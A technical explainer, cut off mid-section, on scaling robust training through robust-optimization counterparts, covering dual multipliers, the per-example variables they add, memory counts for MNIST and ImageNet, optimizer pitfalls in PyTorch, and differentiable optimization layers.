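# Making robust training scale when every training example adds its own variables and constraints

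## What a robust counterpart is and why it grows with the dataset

Robust training fits a machine-learning model so that it performs well under the worst change to its inputs or data within set limits. A robust image classifier should give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly, and a robust model that reads laboratory values should do so when the instruments are slightly off. Most of the mathematics comes from robust optimization, a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that still work when the numbers behind them are uncertain. A. L. Soyster studied robust linear programs in 1973, and the field grew quickly from the late 1990s.

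The field's central tool is the robust counterpart, an ordinary optimization problem that replaces the condition "for every permitted change" with finitely many variables and constraints. In a planning problem with a few dozen uncertain constraints, this adds little to the size of the problem. But a training problem has at least one uncertain term for every example, and a dataset can hold millions of examples, so even a few extra variables per example can outnumber the model's weights.

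The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates three kinds of change: corruption of the training data (outliers, wrong labels), changes to the inputs at test time, and shifts between the population behind the training data and the one the model is later used on. The algebra is easiest to see for changes to the inputs.

### The min-max problem

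Nominal training is ordinary training on unperturbed data, with no robustness requirement. Write $x_i$ for the input of example $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\ell$ for the loss. With $N$ examples, nominal training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Robust training needs one more ingredient, an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every change $\delta$ against which the model must hold up. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, write the robust problem as

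$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

The maximum inside the sum, called the inner maximization, finds the change that maximizes the loss on one example with the weights fixed. Because it is inside the sum, every example gets its own worst change. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, also give each example its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$, such as a ball around $x_i$. They note that finding the exact worst change for a neural network is intractable in general.

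A minimization with a maximization inside it is awkward to solve, because each trial value of the weights requires $N$ new searches. Robust optimization tries to replace the inner maximization with a minimization that has the same optimal value. A solver can then treat the inner and outer minimizations as a single problem.

### The margin constraint of a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier for two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, which predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The product $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ is the margin of example $i$. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the example moves away from the decision boundary. The support vector machine, a classical method for fitting such a classifier, asks for a margin of at least 1 and lets examples fall short at a price:

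$$y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - s_i, \qquad s_i \ge 0.$$

Here $s_i$ is a slack variable, a nonnegative amount by which the constraint may fail, and the objective adds up the slacks. So even nominal training can contain a per-example variable, meaning a quantity other than the weights that has a separate copy for each example. This one is easy to eliminate. The best $s_i$ is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b))$, so people who train by gradient descent put that expression into the objective in place of the slack.

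Now require the constraint to hold for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{U}$. A change $\delta$ moves the margin by $y_i\, w \cdot \delta$. That makes infinitely many constraints, but a classifier that satisfies the hardest one satisfies them all:

$$y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) - \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}} \left(-y_i\, w \cdot \delta\right) \ge 1 - s_i.$$

If the set contains $-\delta$ whenever it contains $\delta$, the maximum does not depend on the label, and the robustness term is $\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}} w \cdot \delta$.

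Suppose there are two features, each of which may move by at most 0.1. This set is the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, where the L-infinity norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry. Let $w = (2, -1)$. For a positive example the worst change is $(-0.1, +0.1)$, which lowers the margin by $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. For any weights, the cost is 0.1 times the sum of their absolute values, that is, 0.1 times the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$. The counterpart reads

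$$y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) - 0.1\,\|w\|_1 \ge 1 - s_i,$$

and the infinite family has shrunk to one constraint with no new variable. (A linear-programming solver does want auxiliary variables to express the absolute values, but only one per weight for the whole dataset. Gradient code needs none.)

The L1 norm appears here because it is the dual of the L-infinity norm, which means it gives the largest value that a linear function can reach over the unit L-infinity ball. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012) state the general rule in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*. Perturbations in a $p$-norm ball of radius $\rho$ can change the function's value by at most $\rho$ times the $q$-norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 would allow a change of $0.1\sqrt{5}$, about 0.22. An L1 ball of the same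 radius would allow a change of 0.2, because the worst perturbation alters only the feature with the largest weight.

The term $0.1\,\|w\|_1$ resembles a regularization penalty. Shaham and colleagues describe a related result, that a solution of least squares with an L1 penalty also solves a robust least-squares problem in which each column of the data matrix may move within a ball. In the classifier, however, the term is inside the margin constraint, so it adds no loss for an example with margin to spare, whereas a regularizer outside the loss penalizes large weights regardless of the examples.

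### A set with two limits

The box is a pessimistic set because it lets every feature take its worst value at once. A common remedy is to add a budget, which keeps the limit of 0.1 on each feature but also requires the absolute changes to sum to at most 0.15. With $w = (2, -1)$, the worst change moves the first feature by 0.1, where each unit has an effect of 2, and the second by the remaining 0.05, where each unit has an effect of 1. The total effect is $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$.

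Spending greedily works here because the set is so simple. Linear-programming duality gives the same number by a route that also covers sets where no such shortcut exists. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the sizes of the two changes. The inner maximization is

$$\max\; 2a_1 + a_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1 \le 0.1,\;\; a_2 \le 0.1,\;\; a_1 + a_2 \le 0.15,\;\; a_1, a_2 \ge 0.$$

Attach a nonnegative number to each limit: $t$ to the budget, $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the limits on the single features. These are the dual variables, or multipliers. The dual problem looks for the cheapest ones that cover the weights:

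$$\min\; 0.15\,t + 0.1\,(r_1 + r_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad t + r_1 \ge 2,\;\; t + r_2 \ge 1,\;\; t, r_1, r_2 \ge 0.$$

The solution is $t = 1$ and $r = (1, 0)$, with value $0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25$, the same as before. Each multiplier is the rate at which the worst case rises as its limit loosens. Raising the budget from 0.15 to 0.16 raises the worst case by 0.01, which is $t$ times the increase. Loosening the limit on the second feature has no effect because the worst change doesn't reach that limit, so $r_2 = 0$.

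Other permitted multipliers give valid answers too, only less sharp ones. For any permitted change and any permitted multipliers,

$$2a_1 + a_2 \;\le\; (t + r_1)a_1 + (t + r_2)a_2 \;=\; t(a_1 + a_2) + r_1a_1 + r_2a_2 \;\le\; 0.15\,t + 0.1\,(r_1 + r_2).$$

No permitted choice of $t$ and $r$ can give a value below the true worst case of 0.25, a property called weak duality. For example, $t = 0$ and $r = (2, 1)$ gives 0.3, the worst case under the box constraint alone, and $t = 1.5$ with $r = (0.5, 0)$ gives 0.275. The best choice gives exactly 0.25. This stronger property, called strong duality, holds for linear programs such as this one.

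Putting the dual in place of the maximum yields the counterpart:

$$y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) - 0.15\,t - 0.1\,(r_1 + r_2) \ge 1 - s_i, \qquad t + r_j \ge |w_j|, \qquad t, r_j \ge 0.$$

Dropping the "min" does not change which $w$ and $b$ are feasible. If some permitted $t$ and $r$ satisfy the constraint, then by weak duality the worst case satisfies it too. Conversely, if the worst case satisfies it, so do the best multipliers. The solver can therefore optimize over $t$ and $r$ along with $w$ and $b$, which adds three variables to the problem.

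This is the standard recipe. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) sets it out in three steps, beginning with the worst-case reformulation and then duality. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which is about getting language models to do such derivations, uses it for three sets with linear limits. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) reproduces a well-known form for the budget set due to Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. This form has one shared variable $z$ for the budget and one variable $p_j$ for every uncertain coefficient. In those units, the example has a budget of 1.5 full deviations, $z = 0.1$ and $p = (0.1, 0)$, and the cost is again $1.5 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25$.

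With $d$ features, a budget set therefore adds $d + 1$ new variables. For a set defined by an arbitrary list of linear limits, Ben-Tal and colleagues give a counterpart with one multiplier per limit. They also treat intersections of norm balls, and their formula gives another way to interpret the example. It uses the new variables to split the weight vector into two parts and assigns each part to one ball. Here $(2, -1) = (1, -1) + (1, 0)$. The budget contributes 0.15 times the largest entry of $(1, -1)$, and the box contributes 0.1 times the sum of the entries of $(1, 0)$.

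### When the copies multiply

In the counterpart above, $t$ and $r$ have no index $i$. This model doesn't need one because the dual problem contains the weights and the limits but not $x_i$. The same multipliers are therefore best for every example, so a linear classifier with a million examples and one shared uncertainty set still has only three extra variables. If the set is asymmetric, so that features can drift up further than down, two copies of these variables are enough, one for each label.

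Examples whose sets differ generally cannot share multipliers in an exact counterpart. Suppose a second example comes from a better instrument, so its first feature can move by only 0.02, while the limit of 0.1 on the second feature and the budget of 0.15 stay the same. With $w = (2, -1)$ the worst case is now $0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14$. The budget no longer matters, and the best multipliers are $t = 0$ and $r = (2, 1)$. Reusing the old ones, $t = 1$ and $r = (1, 0)$, gives $0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17$, which is still a valid bound by weak duality but is larger than the true worst case. The exception is when the sets differ only in scale, with every limit multiplied by the same factor. The worst case then scales by that factor too, so the examples can share one copy of the multipliers.

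In practice, uncertainty sets commonly differ from one example to the next. Pixel values have a fixed range, and the original search for adversarial examples, as Shaham and colleagues describe it, required the altered image to stay within that range, so how far a pixel can move depends on how bright it already is. If the set also includes a budget, each image has its own dual problem. For 10,000 examples with 100 features each, these problems have 1,010,000 multipliers in total, while the linear model itself has 101 parameters.

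Nonlinear models cause the same growth even when every example has the same set. Near a given input, a smooth model responds to a small change roughly as a linear one would, with the gradient of its output in place of $w$. This gradient varies with the input. For example, it might be $(2, -1)$ at one example and $(0.5, 3)$ at another, both under the original budget set. At the second example the worst case, to first order, is $0.3 + 0.025 = 0.325$, and the best multipliers are $t = 0.5$ and $r = (0, 2.5)$. The multipliers from the first example are not permitted there, because they give $t + r_2 = 1$ and the constraint requires at least 3. Reusing them would give 0.25, which is below the true worst case and therefore not a guarantee.

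Models without gradients show the same dependence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how Vos and Verwer turned the min-max problem for decision trees into a single minimization by working out which leaves each sample can reach under a permitted change. These leaves differ from sample to sample, so the exact formulation has to track them for each one.

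Variables can also be shared on the adversary's side of the problem, but this can understate the worst case because the adversary can no longer choose separately for each example. Sharing dual multipliers can overstate the worst case but never understate it, as long as the multipliers stay permitted for every example. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) includes a small experiment with 20 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using ten candidate versions of each image and a network with 11,978 parameters. Separate adversarial weights over the candidates would take 200 numbers. The experiment instead uses one shared vector of ten, so the network minimizes the worst average loss among ten groups of candidates. It measured how quickly several algorithms solve this shared problem, but not how robust the resulting network would be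 to an adversary who can choose separately for each image.

### Concave, convex and neither

So far the margin has been linear in the change. Whether a similar approach works for other functions depends on both the function and the uncertainty set, as *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) notes for robust problems in general.

The key case is a function that is concave in the uncertain quantity, meaning that its graph bends downward like a hill. Let $f(a)$ be such a function, and suppose the requirement is $f(a) \le 0$ for every $a$ in $\mathcal{U}$. Pick any slope $v$ and lay a plane with that slope on top of the graph, as low as it will go. Its height at $a$ is $v \cdot a - f_*(v)$, where

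$$f_*(v) = \inf_a \{\, v \cdot a - f(a) \,\}$$

is the concave conjugate of $f$. The plane lies on or above $f$ everywhere, so

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{U}} f(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{U}} v \cdot a \;-\; f_*(v).$$

The maximum on the right is of a linear function, which dual norms and linear programs already handle. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that when $f$ is concave and a mild regularity condition holds, some slope $v$ turns the inequality into an equality. The counterpart is then exact, with $v$ as a new variable. For example, take $f(a) = a - a^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Its maximum is 0.25, at $a = 0.5$, and the line with slope zero touches the curve there, so $v = 0$ gives equality. The calculations for the set and the function are independent, so one can work out each separately and combine them freely.

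The inequality holds for any function, concave or not. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that without concavity, a solution that satisfies the constraint is still robust, but the constraint may be stricter than necessary. For convex functions, which bend upward like a bowl, the inequality may be useless. For example, no plane of finite height lies above $a^2$ on the whole line. One can require the plane to lie above the function only over the uncertainty set, but finding its height then means maximizing a convex function minus a plane, which is the kind of problem the inequality was meant to avoid. That difference is also convex, so its maximum over a box is at a corner, and a box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners. Finding a high corner by local search doesn't rule out a higher one elsewhere.

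For convex functions, people therefore settle for safe approximations, which are tractable constraints that imply the robust one but also reject some robust solutions. Bertsimas and colleagues review several, including a method by Roos and others that covers any problem convex in both the decision variables and the uncertain ones.

The linear classifier is an exception to the rule. Its hinge loss is convex in $\delta$, yet the counterpart above is exact because the loss never rises when the margin rises. The $\delta$ that minimizes the margin therefore also maximizes the loss, so it is enough to solve the linear problem of minimizing the margin. The same is true of logistic loss. *Robust Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) derives tractable counterparts for support vector machines, logistic regression and decision trees, allowing for errors in both the features and the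 labels.

By contrast, a neural network's output is generally neither convex nor concave in its input. The usual activation, the ReLU, returns $\max(0, z)$, which is convex in $z$. The next layer multiplies it by a weight, and a negative weight makes it concave. A sum of convex and concave terms can be neither. For example, the slope of the tiny network $\max(0, z) - \max(0, z - 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, whereas a convex function's slope never falls and a concave function's slope never rises.

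In 2021, Bertsimas and colleagues named two obstacles to training networks with the tools of robust optimization. The first was that the exact counterparts and safe approximations they reviewed all relied on a function that is convex or concave in the uncertainty. The second was scale. Networks can learn from enormous datasets because backpropagation handles an unconstrained problem well, while robust-optimization techniques "often require the addition of new constraints and variables for each data sample", which makes standard machine-learning software very hard to use. A norm ball around the inputs of a linear classifier is an exception, since it adds no variables or constraints.

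Each obstacle has an obvious workaround, but the two workarounds conflict. One could cut the network into convex and concave pieces and apply the known techniques to each, but every piece would add variables. One could instead replace the loss with its first-order approximation, which is linear in the change and needs no extra variables for a norm ball, but a network's loss curves so strongly that the approximation is very inaccurate. The two methods in the 2021 paper are meant to overcome these drawbacks. aRUB linearizes only the network's output, while RUB splits the network by convexity and then solves for the extra variables in the special case of an L1 ball.

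## Counting the added variables and finding what breaks

A robust counterpart can add nothing, or more numbers than any computer can store, so it helps to take an inventory before writing any code. For every quantity other than the weights, the inventory lists how many numbers one example needs, which constraints they must satisfy, and whether they must be kept from one training step to the next.

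Memory use depends mostly on whether an added variable must be kept between visits to its example. The hinge-loss slack needs no storage, because a formula gives its value whenever the example comes up. Multipliers that a solver finds afresh for each batch take up memory only during that step. But multipliers that gradient descent improves a little at each visit must be stored between visits for every example in the dataset.

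### The count for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, each showing one of ten digits. A fully connected classifier with three hidden layers of 200 units has 239,410 weights, counting biases: 157,000 in the first layer, 40,200 in each of the next two and 2,010 in the last.

Suppose the counterpart attaches a dual variable to every hidden unit. It needs a separate set for each wrong class, because the change that makes an 8 look most like a 3 differs from the one that makes it look most like a 0. Bertsimas and colleagues likewise bound the worst gap between each wrong class's score and the right class's separately, then put all the bounds into the loss. This works for any loss that depends only on the gaps and never falls when one of them grows, such as cross-entropy. With 600 hidden units and nine wrong classes, one image has 5,400 dual variables and the training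 set has 324 million, about 1,350 times the number of weights. In 32-bit numbers, the dual variables take 1.3 GB, while the network takes less than 1 MB. Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps two running averages for every number it trains, which raises the memory for the dual variables to 3.9 GB.

ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG-16 is an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, and its layers are simple enough to count by hand. It applies the ReLU about 13.6 million times per photograph, almost half of them in the first two layers, which each output 64 channels at 224 × 224 positions. The table gives the storage for several designs, excluding optimizer state.

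| Stored for each example | MNIST, numbers per image | MNIST, total | ImageNet, numbers per image | ImageNet, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per hidden unit and wrong class | 5,400 | 1.3 GB | 13.5 billion | 69 PB |
| One per hidden unit | 600 | 144 MB | 13.6 million | 69 TB |
| One per input value | 784 | 188 MB | 150,528 | 771 GB |
| One scalar | 1 | 0.24 MB | 1 | 5.1 MB |

The largest design is awkward but feasible on MNIST, since a current GPU can hold the 3.9 GB it needs. On ImageNet it fails even if nothing is stored between steps, because the dual variables for a single photograph take 54 GB. A single scalar per example takes almost no memory on either dataset. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) uses one multiplier per training example and describes the overhead as negligible when the weights far outnumber the examples.

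If the variables don't have to be kept after each batch, MNIST training needs far less memory. A batch of 128 images has 691,200 dual variables, which take up 2.8 MB, so the main constraint becomes the time it takes to find them rather than the memory to store them.

Counting variables can miss some of the memory a method uses, though. RUB, the method for L1 balls, has no per-example variables, but its objective takes a maximum over two cases per input value, or 1,568 cases for an MNIST image. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that this uses much more memory when inputs are large.

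### Rows outside the batch

Minibatch training draws a small random subset of the examples at each step. With batches of 128, one pass over MNIST (an epoch) takes 469 steps. Each weight gets a gradient at every step, but a stored variable gets one only when the sampler draws its example, about once in 469 steps. By then the weights have changed, and the variable's value still fits the old ones. As a result, an example's bound gets looser as the number of steps since it was last drawn grows. Computing the bound for a fixed set of examples at regular intervals and plotting it against that number of steps will reveal the problem.

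Stored variables can also change while their examples are outside the batch. The natural way to store them is in one table with a row per example, which the software treats as a single parameter. Its gradient then contains zeros for the rows outside the batch. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *SparseAdam*, the library's optimizers skip a parameter whose gradient is missing but still take a step when the gradient is zero. Adam updates its running averages and the parameter from all the values, including the zeros.

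Suppose an entry's running averages are both zero, late enough in training that Adam's correction for early steps no longer matters. When the sampler draws its example, the entry gets a gradient $g$. With the default settings, the average of the gradients becomes $0.1g$ and the average of their squares becomes $0.001g^2$. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, so the entry moves by $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2 learning rates. At the next step the gradient is zero, but the first average is still $0.09g$, so the entry moves by another 2.8. If the example stays out of the batch, these later moves add up to about 29 learning rates. About nine-tenths of the total movement therefore happens after the example has left the batch, using an increasingly outdated gradient.

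SparseAdam avoids this by updating only the entries that appear in the gradient. It requires gradients in a sparse format, which PyTorch's embedding layer (a lookup table) can produce with the right option. Converting an ordinary gradient to that format may take more time than it saves.

Weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step, can do worse damage by turning a valid bound into a false one. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, a table entry loses about 2.3% of its value over an epoch in which it gets no gradient. In the budget-set example with $w = (2, -1)$, the best multipliers were $t = 1$ and $r = (1, 0)$, and the worst case was 0.25. Shrinking those multipliers by 2.3% gives 0.244, which is below the true worst case and so is no longer a valid bound. Nothing crashes, and the loss looks slightly better. Putting the table in its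 own parameter group with a decay of zero fixes this, since PyTorch's optimizers keep separate settings for each group.

One test catches both faults. It copies a few hundred rows, takes a step on a batch that excludes their examples, and checks that the rows still match the copy exactly.

### Constraints and gradient steps

A gradient step does not enforce constraints, so a multiplier that must stay nonnegative can easily become negative. The usual fix is projection, which moves the variable back to the nearest permitted value after each step. For a nonnegativity constraint, projection replaces negative values with zero.

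Constraints that involve the weights are harder. In the budget-set example, the multipliers must satisfy $t + r_j \ge |w_j|$, so the permitted multipliers change whenever the weights do. Suppose a step moves the first weight from 2 to 2.1. The stored multipliers still give 0.25, but the true worst case is now $0.21 + 0.05 = 0.26$. If the table holds one such row per example, a single weight update can invalidate every row, including those for examples outside the batch. Projecting the current batch's multipliers before the weight update doesn't prevent this.

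In this case one can store only $t$ and compute $r_j = \max(0, |w_j| - t)$ whenever the bound is needed. With the new weights and $t = 1$, this gives $r = (1.1, 0)$ and a bound of exactly 0.26. When no such formula exists, the code has to restore the constraints just before each use of the bound.

Attacking the model and comparing the loss with the bound tests for violations. If any permitted change to an input produces a loss above that input's bound, the bound is false. Failing to find such a change is weaker evidence that the bound holds, since the attack may have missed the worst change.

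### Losing track of the example

Each stored variable is indexed by a row number, but training code doesn't always keep a row number attached to the same input. The most common reason is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to help the model generalize. Cutting a 224 × 224 crop from a 256 × 256 photograph allows 1,089 positions, and mirroring doubles that to 2,178 versions. They all share one row, although each has its own hidden activations and therefore its own best multipliers. A scalar that only records how hard an example is may still work reasonably well as an average over the versions, but thousands of multipliers tied to individual hidden units probably won't. Comparing short runs with and without augmentation shows how much of the gap in the bound augmentation causes.

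Streaming data may have no stable row numbers. In single-pass training, where the model sees each example once, a stored variable gets one gradient and the run never uses it again, so storing it has no benefit. A histogram of the table at the end of the run would show almost every value still close to where it started.

An ordinary indexing bug looks similar. If the data loader shuffles the examples and then numbers them by their position in the batch, each row is matched to a different image every epoch. The model may still train, which makes the bug hard to notice. To rule it out, the loader can return a permanent identifier with each example, and a test can check that two epochs pair the same identifiers with the same images.

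Test examples have no stored variables. If the variables are used only in the training loss, the trained classifier doesn't need them to make predictions, but a guarantee about a new input requires computing new multipliers. Comparing a training bound from stored multipliers with a test bound from freshly optimized ones is therefore misleading. A fair comparison freezes the weights and optimizes both sets of multipliers in the same way.

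Training on several GPUs requires deciding where to keep the table. In the common data-parallel arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the parameters, and the GPUs average their gradients after each step. The gradient for the MNIST classifier's weights is just under 1 MB. A dense gradient for 324 million dual variables adds 1.3 GB, nearly all of it zeros, so training slows and the GPUs sit mostly idle. Splitting the table by example removes the extra traffic, but then each GPU must keep drawing the same examples, or the rows must move whenever the sampler reshuffles the examples.

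The table has to be saved in the model's own checkpoint, because the state that a PyTorch optimizer saves contains its running averages but not the parameters. On loading, the optimizer matches saved averages to parameters by their order and doesn't verify the match. If the parameter order has changed, parameters can therefore get the wrong averages without an error message. The same can happen to individual rows of the table if the dataset order has changed. One way to check is to compute the loss on one fixed batch before saving and after loading, then take one further step from each state and compare the losses again. The second comparison is needed because wrong averages have no effect until the optimizer uses them.

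### Solving instead of storing

A conventional solver avoids most of these problems because it enforces the constraints to within a small tolerance and solves for all the variables together, but the problem's size makes this difficult. Interior-point methods, the standard choice when accuracy matters, approach the solution from inside the permitted region and solve a system of linear equations at each iteration. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues, 2026), which describes solvers developed at NVIDIA, notes that most of the computation goes into factorizing that system's matrix once per iteration.

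For a whole training problem, the matrix covers every example at once. Because the examples interact only through the weights, a factorization can eliminate each example's variables separately. For the MNIST classifier, this would still generally leave a dense matrix with 239,410 rows and columns, which would need about 459 GB of storage in 64-bit numbers. The network also makes the full problem nonconvex, so an interior-point method would have no guarantee of finding the best weights.

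A differentiable optimization layer is a neural network layer whose output is the solution to an optimization problem. In robust training, it could take the current weights and one example and return the best multipliers. This still requires a solver, but the solver would handle only one example at a time. Nothing would have to be stored between steps, test examples would get multipliers too, and data augmentation would cause no problems.

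Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built such a layer for quadratic programs. Leaving out equality constraints, the layer minimizes $\tfrac12 z^\top Q z + q^\top z$ subject to $Gz \le h$. At the solution, $z$ and the multipliers $\lambda$ satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which include

$$Qz + q + G^\top \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda_j\,(Gz - h)_j = 0 \;\text{ for every } j.$$

When $q$, $G$ or $h$ changes slightly, $z$ and $\lambda$ must change so that these equations still hold. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system for the change in $z$ and $\lambda$, which backpropagation can use to pass gradients through the layer. The solver has already factorized nearly the same matrix in its last iteration, so the backward pass adds almost no computation.

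Amos and Kolter's differentiability result requires a positive definite $Q$, but the dual problems in the budget-set example are linear, so $Q = 0$. Adding a small quadratic term fixes this, and they add 0.1 times the identity matrix when their layer learns Sudoku. In robust training, the resulting multipliers still satisfy the original constraints, so putting them into the original formula gives a valid bound that is only slightly too high.

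The forward pass is the slowest part. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, and in 2017 Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at under 1,000 dimensions. Their solver took 0.18 seconds for a batch of 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints each. At that speed, solving one such problem per MNIST image would add 84 seconds to an epoch. The large design in the table needs nine problems per image with 600 variables each, which would take about 46 hours per epoch under cubic scaling. This is a rough extrapolation from an old GPU and a solver that doesn't exploit sparsity, but ordinary training of the same network takes only seconds per epoch.

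### Optimization layers in 2025 and 2026

CVXPYlayers, the best-known general library, accepts any problem that fits its modelling rules, including the cone problems that Euclidean uncertainty sets produce. For years it ran only on the CPU, so every step had to copy data off the GPU and back. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (2025) set out to remove this copying by computing the derivatives on the GPU. In *Pinet* (2025), 25 epochs on a small benchmark took about 10 minutes with CVXPYlayers, compared with 28 seconds on a CPU and 4 seconds on a GPU for a purpose-built projection layer. According to CVXPYlayers' *Solve and differentiate Convex Optimization problems on the GPU*, the library has supported GPU solvers since version 1.0 and can return the multipliers along with the solution.

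Much of the recent research reduces the computation or memory that the backward pass needs. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the KKT matrix. Its FFOLayer solves the problem once, treats the constraints that hold with equality as fixed, solves a slightly perturbed version and estimates the gradient from the difference. Its peak memory stayed nearly constant as problems grew, whereas CVXPYlayers ran out of memory at 1,000 variables. *dOPT* (Yang, Magoon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the problem near its solution with a simpler one that has only equality constraints and the same derivatives, so the backward pass needs a single linear solve.

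But robust training often doesn't need these derivatives. When the loss is the bound itself, training needs only the gradient of the problem's optimal value, which the envelope theorem gives without differentiating the solution. In the example with $w = (2, -1)$, the gradient of the worst case with respect to $w$ is the worst change, $(0.1, -0.05)$. A solver that returns the solution and its multipliers has already computed everything needed for this gradient.

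dOPT doesn't speed up the forward solve. On random cone problems of size 500, the forward pass took 64 seconds and the backward pass took 0.18 seconds. At size 700, the forward pass took 347 seconds.

NVIDIA's solver speeds up the forward pass. For a portfolio problem with 5,000 assets, Zhao and colleagues at NVIDIA measured 25.8 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass together, against 3.55 seconds with CVXPYlayers on a CPU. But a training loop needs many solutions at once, and here the gain is smaller. One problem with 1,000 assets took 15.8 milliseconds and 16 of them took 260 milliseconds, so solving them together saved no time per problem. A scheduler meant to batch them on the GPU was slightly slower than a plain loop. If each of the nine problems per MNIST image took 15.8 milliseconds, an epoch would take 2.4 hours.

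*Batched optimization solvers* (Klamkin, Montoison and colleagues, 2026) presents a GPU solver for many linear programs in parallel and lists neural optimization layers among its uses. It describes the current interface as one for experts. It also notes that similar problems in a batch probably have similar solutions, but that it is unclear how an interior-point method could exploit this. The dual problems for the images in a batch share a network, so they are a natural case to try.

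### Measuring the overhead

Published speed ratios need careful reading. At size 500, dOPT's backward pass was about 250 times as fast as FFOLayer's, but dOPT was only 1.7 times as fast overall because both used the same forward solver. FFOLayer's backward pass failed on four of the ten problems, so its average covers only the other six. In the NVIDIA comparison, the GPU solver was 137 times as fast as CVXPYlayers, but the same group's CPU version was 23 times as fast. The GPU therefore accounts for a factor of about six, and better software accounts for the rest.

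For a training method, peak memory should include the table, its optimizer state and its gradient, wherever they are stored. Keeping the table in ordinary RAM or on disk saves GPU memory but adds transfers, so GPU memory and transfers belong in separate columns. The number of forward and backward passes per step is useful because it doesn't depend on the hardware. For example, an inner search with ten gradient steps adds ten of each. This count leaves out time spent in a solver, which needs its own entry.

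The most important measurement is the time to reach a target, such as 90% accuracy on test images under a fixed attack. A method that adds only 20% to the time per step still takes 2.4 times as long if it needs twice as many steps. Every method needs the same target, because a stored bound and an attack measure different things. If one method stops when its own bound is good enough and another stops when it resists an attack, their times aren't comparable. The total should also include setup time, particularly for solvers that take a long time on their first problem and are quick afterwards.

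Tuning is the added work that people most often fail to count. A table of multipliers needs its own learning rate, starting value and projection rule. Amos and Kolter found that their layers needed more tuning than standard ones, partly because many settings of the constraints describe the same problem. Baselines need tuning too. In the FFOLayer experiments, a competing method, LPGD, first ran at the solver tolerance from its original paper and failed to converge on two of the tasks. A tighter tolerance made the comparison fairer. Trying as many configurations for the baseline as for the new method, and reporting the number tried for each, keeps the new method from winning only because it was tuned more.

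## Solving the counterpart as written on small networks

The simplest way to handle the added variables and constraints is to keep them all and give the whole problem to an optimization solver. This is routine for a robust linear classifier. For neural networks, it works only in a few small cases, and two of the three designs below rely on requiring that no permitted change to the input switches a hidden unit on or off.

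### A convex program for one hidden layer

Training a ReLU network is a nonconvex problem because the weights determine on which examples each hidden unit is linear and on which it is zero. In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen found a way to avoid this nonconvexity for networks with one hidden layer. A unit's activation pattern is the list of training examples on which it is active. Once the pattern is fixed, the unit's output on each example is linear in its weights. There are finitely many patterns, so a program can include units for all of them and let regularization set the useless ones to zero.

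Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, extended this idea to robust training. Each pattern $i$ gets two weight vectors, $v_i$ for a unit that raises the network's output and $w_i$ for a unit that lowers it. Let $D_{ik}$ be 1 if example $k$ is active in pattern $i$ and 0 if not. The output on example $k$ is then $\sum_i D_{ik}\, x_k \cdot (v_i - w_i)$, and the constraints

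$$(2D_{ik} - 1)\, x_k \cdot v_i \ge 0, \qquad (2D_{ik} - 1)\, x_k \cdot w_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } i \text{ and } k$$

keep each vector consistent with its pattern. Every pattern therefore adds two constraints per training example.

Weight decay also becomes convex. A unit with input weights $u$ and output weight $\alpha$ affects the output only through the product $\alpha u$, and for a given product, the minimum of the penalty $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2 + \alpha^2)$ is $\|\alpha u\|$. The program can therefore penalize the Euclidean norms of $v_i$ and $w_i$ directly. Pilanci and Ergen proved that the program's minimum equals that of ordinary training if the network is wide enough, and that $N + 1$ units always suffice.

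For the robust version, suppose every feature may move by up to $\epsilon$. Bai and colleagues require each example to stay on the same side of every unit's boundary throughout its box:

$$(2D_{ik} - 1)\, x_k \cdot v_i \ge \epsilon\, \|v_i\|_1,$$

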